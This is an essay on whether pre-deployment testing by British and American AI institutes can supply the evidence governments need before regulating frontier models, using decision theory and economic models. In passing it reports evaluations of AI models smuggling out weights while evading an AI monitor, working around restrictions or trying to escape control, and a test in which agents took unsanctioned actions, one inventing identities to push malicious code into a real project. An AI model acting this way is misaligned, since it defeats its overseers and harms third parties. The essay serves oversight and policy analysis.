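# Can pre-deployment evaluations and AI safety institutes supply the evidence that governments wait for before regulating?

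## Testing first and legislating later

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies to test these models, often before release, and report the results to ministers and officials. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The United States has a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither body can stop a company from releasing a model, and neither government has imposed binding national safety rules on companies that build frontier models.

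Testing first and legislating later is a form of advisory-first governance, in which a government sets up bodies to study a technology and advise on it before giving anyone binding powers over it. The argument for trying this predates modern AI, but the approach makes sense only if the study produces the understanding that the government lacks.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, argued that avoiding a technology's harmful effects requires knowing that it has or will have them, and being able to change the technology to prevent them. These two conditions tend to hold at different times. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its social consequences to justify controlling it, and by the time the consequences are plain, control has become slow and costly.

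Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but they could not foresee air pollution, lead in petrol or the drain on non-renewable resources. Their successors could see these problems but found change very hard, partly because mature technologies depend on one another, so changing one forces changes to many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds the political reason that groups with an interest in a technology's survival gather around it and obstruct control.

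A government that accepts both halves of the dilemma can legislate now, without knowing what it is guarding against, or wait and find out after companies, customers and whole industries have organized themselves around the technology. Advisory-first governance seems to offer a way out. The government pays to learn about the technology early on, stays free to act, and writes binding rules once it knows what they should contain. This works only if the government learns enough before the technology becomes hard to control, and is able to act at that point.

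Collingridge would probably have distrusted the plan to test first and legislate later. On Croy's account, he thought that attempts to predict a new technology's effects were doomed, even sophisticated ones that weigh probabilities and expected gains, because people at that stage know too little to assign probabilities. His own advice addressed the other half of the dilemma: decision-makers should prefer choices that are easy to correct, where mistakes can be detected quickly and easily, do little damage and take little to fix. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but engage little with the rest of his work. Alongside the advice about correction, they list several other recommendations, including keeping a range of technical options open so that society does not come to rely on one.

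A government that applied this advice to AI would give less priority to a testing institute and more to the power to halt or reverse a release. It would want that power before it knew whether it would need it, and an institute that only advises does not provide it.

Croy thinks that Collingridge went too far. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without some estimate of how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated what monitoring exhaust fumes would cost, because nobody knew to worry about them. So even Collingridge's remedy needs some ability to predict. Croy thinks that many technologies, perhaps most, fall between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. People can partly predict their effects, and how far they can do so is a matter for investigation.

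The best defence of a testing institute seems to be that its staff can be useful without foreseeing what AI will do to society. They only have to give a government enough information, early enough, for it to act better than it would by guessing.

### What the British government was waiting for

Britain set out this kind of reasoning in unusual detail. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government proposed, in a white paper, that existing regulators should apply five general principles to AI in their own fields. In its response to the consultation eleven months later, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the government wrote that AI would ultimately require legislation in every country "once understanding of risk has matured". It argued that rules made too soon could miss the real risks, go out of date quickly, hold back innovation or leave the government unable to adapt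 as new risks appeared. This last worry is close to Collingridge's, but it is about how hard laws can be to change, rather than technologies.

Ministers put off the decision to regulate, but they expected some mandatory measures eventually for the small number of companies that build the most capable models. The thresholds might combine the computing power used in training with scores on capability tests. Ministers also conceded that intense competition made it necessary to watch whether companies kept their promises, that commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and that voluntary governance would become much harder if more firms reached the frontier.

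Section 5.2.3 of the response gives the conditions under which the government would consider binding rules. It would have to determine that existing mitigations were no longer adequate and have identified targeted interventions that would reduce the risks. It would also have to be insufficiently confident that all the relevant parties would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and judge that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. Finally, it would need to be confident that mandatory measures would reduce risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

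These conditions favour waiting. All of them must be met, and most require a positive finding that mitigations are inadequate, that existing powers are insufficient, or that a new rule would work. If evidence is missing on any of these points, the law stays as it is. The condition on voluntary measures is the exception, because doubt is enough to meet it. Section 5.2.3 gives no figure for an adequate mitigation or an undue burden, and no date by which understanding should have matured. The law firm Cooley's *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation* noted that the government expected to publish an update on new duties for developers by the end of 2024, but that government lost office in July.

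Put as questions for evidence to answer, the conditions come to this:

1. **How dangerous are the models?** What serious harm could the most capable ones do, or help people to do, how likely is it, and how much of it do existing mitigations prevent?
2. **Do voluntary measures suffice?** Do all the developers that matter take the precautions they have promised, do the precautions work, and could existing law deal with whatever risk remains?
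3. **Which intervention would work?** What rule would reduce the risk, which developers or models should it cover, and what would it cost in innovation and competition?

Testing models gives governments more direct evidence about the danger than about whether voluntary measures suffice or which intervention to choose. Whether voluntary measures suffice depends largely on how companies behave, including companies that share nothing with the testers, and a government can learn only part of this by examining a model. Choosing an intervention means judging rules that may not yet exist anywhere.

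The response also contains a longer list of policy questions that ministers had not settled, and these divide in much the same way. Test results could directly inform some of them, such as whether benchmark scores should help to set the threshold for intervention, or whether certain abilities should trigger controls on open release. Model testing would not settle the others, which concern enforcement, civil and criminal liability, and how to avoid shutting new firms out of the market.

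### The institutes and their powers

British ministers said their first challenge was that they did not fully understand what the most powerful AI systems could do, and urgently needed to. The government gave a new institute the task of finding out. Both this institute and its American counterpart have since changed their names.

- **November 2023.** The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute, which it called the first government-backed organisation of its kind. The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same month and placed it within NIST.
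- **14 February 2025.** The British body became the AI Security Institute, according to a note that heads the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.
- **June 2025.** The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Slides from NIST (2025) attribute the plan to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and keep the centre within the agency.
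- **2 June 2026.** President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told several agencies to design a voluntary framework for government access to frontier models before release.
- **Autumn 2026.** CAISI became CAISSI. The change probably follows from an order that Trump signed on 29 September, which, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence". The new name was in use by 12 October, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

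UK AISI was set up to evaluate advanced models, carry out basic research on AI safety, and pass information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. If its staff found a potentially dangerous ability, they would, where appropriate, talk to the developer about mitigations and work with the government's existing risk and regulatory bodies. Ministers stated in 2024 that the institute was not a regulator.

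The institute's legal position was the same in November 2026. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The committee pointed out that because the institute depended on voluntary cooperation, a developer could withhold a new model from the institute before release or keep quiet about an incident. A developer could also go ahead when it disagreed with the institute about a model's safety, because nobody has the power to restrict or halt deployment. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that the institute has still been highly effective, and counts similar organisations in ten other countries, but it too says the institute relies on the goodwill of the companies it tests.

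The American centre similarly lacks power, but its purpose is rather different. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, looks for back doors in those of adversaries, and helps to develop voluntary standards. The June 2026 order set up a separate, classified process for assessing models' cyber abilities and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It has become less clear who directs the centre, since its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White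 House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Nothing in that order makes release conditional on a test. Under section 3(c), the provisions on frontier models cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The order opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation", and one of CAISSI's listed tasks is to guard American technology against unnecessary regulation by foreign governments. So the idea of testing now and legislating once the government understands more fits Britain in 2024 much better than the United States in 2026. The American government wants the knowledge, but its published reasons concern security and competition, and neither the order nor the centre's list of tasks promises legislation once the government has that knowledge.

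The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office binding powers over developers of general-purpose models. The office can therefore require cooperation that the British and American bodies have to request.

### What a pre-deployment evaluation is

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model before its release, carried out by the developer or an outside body such as UK AISI. In Collingridge's terms the timing is attractive because the developer can still retrain the model, add protections or hold it back, and no customers depend on it yet. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, this is also the last chance to take these steps, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. According to the British response of 2024, test results could inform how a developer releases a model and what precautions it takes first.

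UK AISI also tests models after release, and would ideally do so at intervals throughout a model's life. A developer may connect a released model to new tools, such as web search, and outsiders may find new ways to improve its performance.

A **capability** evaluation tests what a model can do. If the ability could lead to serious harm, the test is a dangerous-capability evaluation. One such ability is self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself across the internet without human help. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes 50 tasks that break this ability into its parts. In one task, the model has to smuggle out a model's parameters while completing a legitimate job and avoiding detection by a second AI model acting as judge.

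A **propensity** evaluation tests what a model tends to do. This can differ from what the model is able to do, since a model that could evade human control may never try, and a weaker one may try often and fail. UK AISI's work includes studying whether models tend to take severely misaligned actions, such as trying to escape human control permanently. In a simple version, testers might give a model an ordinary office task on a mock computer network, put a restriction in its way, and count how often it works around the restriction instead of stopping.

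The third target is the **safeguards**, the measures that stop users from getting harmful help. UK AISI and partners elsewhere in the British government wrote a set of requests for technical assistance with crime, including one for advice on embezzling from an employer without the auditors noticing. Testers reworded and repeated the requests to make a large collection and put them to a range of models. Another language model then graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. A high share of substantial answers suggests that the developer's refusal training is weak. The institute also treats a high share as a sign of the model's propensity to comply. These interpretations overlap because refusal training works by changing what a model tends to do. The institute acknowledges that the test covers only text and single requests, and that it measures whether the model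 complies, not how much a criminal would gain from the answer.

Capability and propensity results help to show how dangerous models are. Safeguard results do too, and they also give some evidence of whether voluntary measures suffice, because where no law requires a safeguard, developers choose whether to add one. This evidence covers only developers whose models the testers have seen. Tests may help governments choose an intervention by showing which safeguard holds up better, but they do not compare possible laws.

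Evaluators have also acknowledged from early on that their tests may not be able to show that a model is safe. In 2024 British ministers wrote that UK AISI would not designate any system as safe, because it was not clear that the available techniques could justify such a verdict. The AI Security Institute itself has called the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certificates of safety. This limit matters most when a test finds nothing. Under the 2024 conditions, a danger that existing mitigations fail to contain would move the government towards legislation, but if a test finds no danger, the government keeps waiting, whether the model is harmless or the testers missed something.

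## When a test result can change a regulator's decision

A government that delays regulating until it has test results needs a way to judge whether the results are worth the wait. Decision theorists use the **value of information**, which is how much a decision-maker reduces expected loss by deciding after seeing a result instead of before. (Expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities.) By this definition, a test has no value if the government would make the same decision whatever the result, even if the testers learn a lot from it.

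### A worked example

Suppose a regulator must either allow or restrict the release of a new model, and thinks there is a 10% chance the model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm to society, and releasing a harmless one would do none. Restricting the model would lose benefits equivalent to 5 units of harm, whether or not it is dangerous. These figures are made up, but the reasoning works for any others.

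Without a test, release has an expected loss of 10 (a 10% chance of losing 100) and restriction always loses 5, so the regulator should restrict. Restriction is better whenever the chance of danger is above 5%.

Now add a test that makes two kinds of error. Its miss rate, *m*, is the probability that it clears a dangerous model, and its false-alarm rate, *f*, is the probability that it flags a harmless one. If *p* is the chance of danger before the test, Bayes' rule gives the chance of danger after a clean result:

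*p* × *m* / [*p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)]

The numerator counts the dangerous models the test clears, and the denominator counts all the models it clears. Take 1,000 models like this one, of which 100 are dangerous. A test with a 20% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate clears 20 of the dangerous models and 810 of the 900 harmless ones. So 20 of the 830 cleared models are dangerous, or 2.4%, which is below the 5% threshold, and the regulator should now allow their release. The test flags the other 170 models, of which 80 are dangerous, or 47%, and the regulator should restrict those. Restricting 170 models causes a loss of 850 and releasing 20 dangerous ones causes a loss of 2,000, for an average of 2.85 per model. The loss without the test was 5 per model, so the test reduces it by 2.15.

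If the miss rate is 50%, the test clears 50 of the dangerous models, and a clean result lowers the chance of danger only to 5.8%. The chance has nearly halved, but the regulator should still restrict every model, so its expected loss is still 5. With these costs and this false-alarm rate, the test becomes worthless to the regulator once the miss rate passes about 43%.

| Test | Chance of danger after a clean result | Better choice after a clean result | Expected loss | Value of the test |
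|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5 | – |
| 20% miss rate, 10% false alarms | 2.4% | Release | 2.85 | 2.15 |
| 50% miss rate, 10% false alarms | 5.8% | Restrict | 5 | 0 |
| No errors | 0% | Release | 0.5 | 4.5 |

This regulator starts out cautious, so only a clean result can change its decision. A government that has put off legislation starts from the opposite default, because developers release models unless someone intervenes. Suppose it puts the chance of danger at 3%. Without any test it would allow release, for an expected loss of 3, and a clean result would not change that decision. A flag from the better test would raise the chance of danger to about 20%, enough to justify restriction. Even the test with the 50% miss rate would cut this government's expected loss from 3 to about 2.1, because it still catches half of the dangerous models.

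With the costs above, the better test can change the decision for any starting chance between about 0.7% and 19%, so officials who disagree widely about the danger could still agree that the test is worth running. This partly answers the objection that nobody knows what starting chance to use. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. Collingridge had much the same doubt about new technologies in general. Officials still need some idea of the costs and error rates, though, and nobody has reliable miss rates for real dangerous-capability evaluations.

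The test is also worth nothing if nobody can restrict the model, because release then goes ahead whatever the result and the expected loss stays at 10. Restricting every model, even without a test, lowers the expected loss from 10 to 5. In this example, the power to restrict is therefore worth more than twice as much as the better test, which fits Collingridge's preference for keeping decisions easy to correct.

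Under a voluntary system, the developer decides whether to release a model, and its losses may differ from society's. Suppose the developer would bear only 10 of the 100 in losses from releasing a dangerous model, but all of the 5 in losses from restricting a model. It would hold a model back only if the chance of danger were above 50%. A flag from the better test raises that chance to 47%, so the developer would still release the model. A company that worried more about its reputation, or about other people, might well hold the model back, in which case the test would have some value even without a law.

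*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) warns that competition between developers can make this worse by keeping people from building good tests or acting on good estimates. In the paper's model, testers rank dangers by severity on a single scale and report the highest level they detect, which is a lower bound on what the AI system can do. If the tests are equally sensitive along the scale, the probability of missing a system that has passed a danger threshold is *e*^(−*kd*), where *k* is the sensitivity and *d* is how far past the threshold the system has gone. Tests will therefore almost always miss a system that has only just passed the threshold, and the miss rate falls to 20% only when *k* × *d* reaches about 1.6. A single miss rate, like the one in the worked example, is a simplification because the same tests can be poor at catching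 the first dangerous model and good at catching a much stronger one.

### Waiting when a choice cannot be undone

The regulator in the example decides once, but a real regulator can often wait, and economists have studied the value of waiting since the 1970s. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considers a planner who can develop wild land now or later and expects to learn more about how much people will value it in its natural state. The planner can still develop preserved land if few people turn out to value it that way, but cannot undo development if many do. This is a reason to favor preservation somewhat, even for a planner who is not averse to risk, and Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict development to some extent.

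Economists call this extra credit quasi-option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is a real prospect of learning more.

The release of an open-weight model fits the description well. The government in the earlier example puts the chance of danger at 3%. If it must decide today, it allows release and expects to lose 3. If it can hold the release until the better test is finished, its expected loss falls to about 1.2, so it should accept any delay that causes a loss of less than about 1.8. The case for delay is weaker for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, because the developer can withdraw the model if a later test goes badly, although harm may occur before then.

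The value of waiting depends as much on the prospect of learning as on irreversibility. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that, when the choice is between full development and none, the option value cannot exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. So a regulator gains nothing by holding back a model to wait for a test that could not change the decision.

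People also use this argument against regulation, with the law rather than the release as the commitment to postpone. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, appeals to the "option value of information" to support what it calls strategic forbearance by regulators. British ministers reasoned similarly in 2024, when they worried that early rules might leave them unable to adapt. The argument favors postponing whichever is harder to undo, and lawmakers can partly control how hard a law is to undo. The same research group recommends that AI rules expire unless renewed. Such a rule commits a government to fairly little, so delaying it gains less, whereas nobody can make an open-weight model expire.

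### Economic models of regulating while learning

Arrow and Fisher's planner simply learns more as time passes. Economists who have applied this kind of reasoning to AI disagree about how a government learns, so they give different advice.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the model treats as a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, so the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first, starting with the sectors where the potential damage is smallest, and then faster as confidence grows.

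In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, society initially puts the chance that a disaster lies ahead at 20%. If one does, it arrives after 20 years on average, does damage worth between one and five times the output of each sector using the technology, and leaves half of those sectors unable to go back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years, or almost 60 if the new technology improves faster. They explain that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, and that when growth is fast most of the benefits lie far in the future, so delaying now gives up little. The result holds when the potential damage is larger than the benefits. For sectors where the damage would be small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

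The pace is slow largely because waiting reveals so little. On these numbers, a quiet year is like a test with a 95% miss rate. It lowers the 20% belief only to about 19%, and even 20 quiet years leave it above 8%. Without regulation, companies would move much faster, because they count only the damage that falls on them. One remedy Acemoglu and Lensman propose is to keep the technology out of the riskiest sectors until a set date.

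They assume that knowledge arrives at the same rate however many people use the technology, arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms show up only when people use the technology. His model of learning by doing has two periods, and the chance of spotting a real harm in the first equals the share of possible use that the regulator allows.

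If use is reversible, learning by doing favours faster adoption. Gans's model shows this with the costs of the worked example, equal weight on both periods and a 7% chance of danger. A regulator considering only one period should refuse, since it would gain 5 and expect to lose 7. But a period of full use reveals whether the technology is harmful. There is a 93% chance that it is not, in which case the second period yields another 5. This makes the total positive, as it is for any chance of danger up to about 9.5%. Under lab learning this reason for early use disappears, because the knowledge arrives whether or not the technology is in use.

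When use is irreversible, allowing partial use at first can be the best choice both for a regulator that would otherwise allow full use and for one that would otherwise allow none. With the same costs, a regulator that put the chance of danger at 4% would allow full use if it could learn nothing, but should allow only about 63% in the first period. One that put the chance at 5.5% would allow none if it could learn nothing, but should allow about 45% in order to learn. Both figures depend on Gans's assumption that harm scales with the amount of use. If a single early user could cause a catastrophe, limited use would be a much more dangerous way to learn about the danger.

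In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a regulator who chooses how many people try a system first. They call this beta testing and give the example of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. They assume that developers are more optimistic about the risks than the regulator, who cannot observe how optimistic they are. Making developers pay for harm after it happens then works badly, because optimists do not expect to pay much. A tax in advance would have to be higher for optimists, who would pretend to be worried to avoid the higher rate. The best policy in their model is to cap the number of early users when uncertainty is high, observe what happens, and then either approve full release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

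This result relies on powers that neither the British nor the American institute has. It also relies on Guerreiro and colleagues' stated assumption that approval and withdrawal are both possible outcomes before the trial. The test in the worked example had value under the same condition. The result also depends on the set-up. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that regulatory approval or mandatory testing was insufficient, and favoured mandatory testing combined with liability for harm. If release is irreversible, the trial itself does the damage it was meant to prevent, so the 2026 version recommends that the regulator skip the trial, allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected costs, and forbid the rest.

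Much of the disagreement is about how many people have to use an AI system before its harms become visible. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, this can range from a tiny group of users, which is close to learning in a lab, to a case where only release to the whole population is certain to reveal the risks, which is closer to Gans's learning by doing. The number probably differs from one harm to another. Gans thinks that lab learning works where the process under study behaves the same way outside the lab, as with drugs or building codes, and less well where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. By that standard, testers are more likely to find out before release whether a model can break into a computer network than how it will affect schools or employment. A government that waits for a testing institute to explain the second kind of harm could wait a long time.

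### How much evidence to ask for

All of these economists give their regulators a clear rule for when to act, but real governments have to argue about it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, because AI abilities change quickly while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench useless or even harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, makes no policy recommendations. It aims to ease the dilemma by setting out what researchers know and where the gaps are.

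One response is to require more evidence for more drastic measures. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen co-authors argued that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers make major commitments. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people could already do without it, and to prepare a blueprint in advance that matches policy responses to different conditions in society. They also called for incident reporting, monitoring and a registry. Bommasani and a larger group argued in *Science* in 2025 that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as follow it.

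Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but think that high standards of proof favour inaction. One reason is that the available evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. They note that the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, a record that helped engineers discount safety warnings. Companies also control much of the evidence. Microsoft, for example, fixed Bing Chat after it began threatening users in 2023, but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. They also criticize the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to industry.

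The history of tobacco shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not every such demand is an abuse. In the worked example, if the regulator may restrict a model only when it is more likely than not to be dangerous, even the better test can't justify a restriction, because a flag raises the probability of danger to only 47%. The regulator therefore lets every model be released, and the expected loss is 10. Restricting every model without testing would have produced a smaller expected loss. But if restricting a model caused a loss of 50 instead of 5, a threshold of 50% would be exactly right. A high standard of proof therefore makes sense only when the restriction itself would cause a large loss.

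Developers have sometimes acted on much less than proof. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Casper and colleagues base their own proposal on a similar distinction, between substantive and process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register models, assess risks, pay for independent assessments or report incidents. It usually costs much less and produces the missing evidence, so limited understanding is a reason to adopt it sooner. They argue that without such rules, companies have a motive to avoid learning too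 much about the dangers of their systems, since lawyers warn that a written record of a known danger can lose a case in court.

This seems the stronger position on rules that produce information, though the two sides disagree less than their argument suggests. Both want registration and incident reports. Casper and colleagues complain mainly that the 2024 article gave regulators no particular role in obtaining them. In the worked example, a rule that gave testers enough access to cut the miss rate from 50% to 20% would be worth up to 2.15 to the cautious regulator, who would not first need to show that any model was dangerous. The gain still depends on a regulator, a court or the developer being able to act on the better results.

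Casper and colleagues listed fifteen measures of this kind and checked which of them seven jurisdictions had adopted by February 2025. The European Union had adopted nine in full and five in part. Britain had adopted only one, its government institute.

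## What developers let governments test

A test's chance of missing a dangerous model depends on the testers' skill and the access the developer gives them. In Britain and the United States, a developer can refuse to share a model. A developer that agrees still has a lot of influence over which version the testers see, how long they have it and how much of its internal workings they can examine.

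### Which developers take part

The American testing agreements began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute. The companies agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after public release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. The Trump administration kept the agreements, but MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that CAISI had renegotiated them to reflect the administration's priorities.

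CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements also cover joint research and allow testing in classified settings. Specialists from other parts of government can take part, and they may have secret information about weapons or cyberattacks that the developers lack.

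Meta, another large American developer, is not one of the five. Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026) reported that Meta was among the companies due at the White House in August 2026 to discuss a separate set of cyber tests.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs on 8 July 2026 that UK AISI had evaluated all the recent "core frontier models" from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He added that Britain was the only country outside the United States that could test those companies' closed models before release.

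Narayan named only three companies, and he has avoided questions about the others. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access as Google DeepMind gave to Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give a running commentary on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In March he gave much the same answer to a question about xAI's Grok, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, 2026). MPs therefore cannot work out which developers have stayed outside the arrangement. They need that information to judge whether voluntary measures suffice, which was one of the government's conditions for legislating.

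### The executive order's 30 days

Executive order 14409, of June 2026, created a second American route separate from CAISI's agreements. Under section 3, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model", a label the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) assigns using a classified cyber benchmark. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government also choose together which partners get the model early, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

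The order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum. This period comes before release to the trusted partners, and the order does not specify how much later the public release must come. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR, an earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14.

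Only cyber ability makes a model "covered". A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping people grow pathogens would fall outside this framework, although CAISI has a wider remit and could still test it under its own agreements. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors, because they do not depend on developers for money. If the threshold were too high, the framework could miss a dangerous model, and few people could notice because the benchmark is secret.

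A White House official said that the voluntary testing framework was complete by its deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). TechTarget questions whether it will be voluntary in practice for companies that want federal contracts. The administration had also put pressure on developers in other ways. In June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of a model, soon after a government directive had led Anthropic to withdraw two of its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not the company's "preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

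### Who tests first

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Politico reported the request on 24 September and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. A senior administration official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and justified the policy by saying, "Because they're American companies".

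Anthropic had already declined to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to UK AISI. This was its second refusal in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic said that only a set of American organizations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

The White House soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The newspaper also reported that Narayan had lobbied privately for the change (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). The administration could make the same request again, since Britain has no agreement or law to prevent it.

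The order of testing affects what the second tester can learn. If American agencies use most of the time before release, British testers have to hurry or test a model that is already in use. Losing the second test altogether could let more dangerous models through. If each institute's test missed 20% of dangerous models and their errors were independent, only 4% would get past both. If a flag from either test counted, a 10% false alarm rate would also rise to 19%. But the errors are probably not independent, because the two institutes have worked closely together. NIST (2025) credits joint work by CAISI and UK AISI with security improvements at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Institutes that share methods are likely to miss some of the same problems, so a second test would help less than this calculation suggests.

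Britain's access to models had shown signs of trouble before September. At the July hearing, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said that the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models in the preceding weeks. Narayan, while defending the system, called Britain's ability to get models for testing "very tenuous".

### What the testers receive

Developers often keep changing a model until its release, and sometimes afterwards. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), based on conversations with dozens of evaluation experts and people who work on safety in other industries, warned of a "bait-and-switch" in which testers examine one version and the public receives another. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a small late change can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably or override a safety feature. At the July hearing, the MP Charlie Maynard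 cited a recent case in which UK AISI had been unable to verify how well the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked. Testers in that position may know a good deal about the model's abilities, but they cannot tell the government whether the protections on the released product work.

A "version" also includes the access and permissions a model is given. An agent with passwords, internet access and permission to run programs can do things the same model cannot in a chat window. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) points out that any testing law would have to settle whether it covers the model alone or the whole agent.

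Testers need access to a model both with and without its safeguards. If a model with safeguards refuses to plan a cyberattack, testers cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards stopped it. The difference matters if criminals later find a way around the refusals or steal the model. But testing the model without safeguards does not show how well they would hold up against ordinary users' requests.

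NIST says that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. In late July 2026, UK AISI tested agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had internet access, and the developers' cyber classifiers, which block hacking requests, were switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 actions that the testers had not sanctioned. One agent invented online identities and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real open-source project. The attempt failed, and the institute found no resulting harm. eWeek notes that the set-up differed so much from a commercial product that the results provide little direct evidence of what customers would see. But they give a government information about the models' behaviour that a test of the protected product might well have missed.

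Maynard also complained that UK AISI had only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because its testing window had been shortened. Narayan disputed that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models. He said its results appeared in the safety documents published with the models, and offered the committee more detail. They could both be right, since testers can complete a set of evaluations and still have too little time to find everything.

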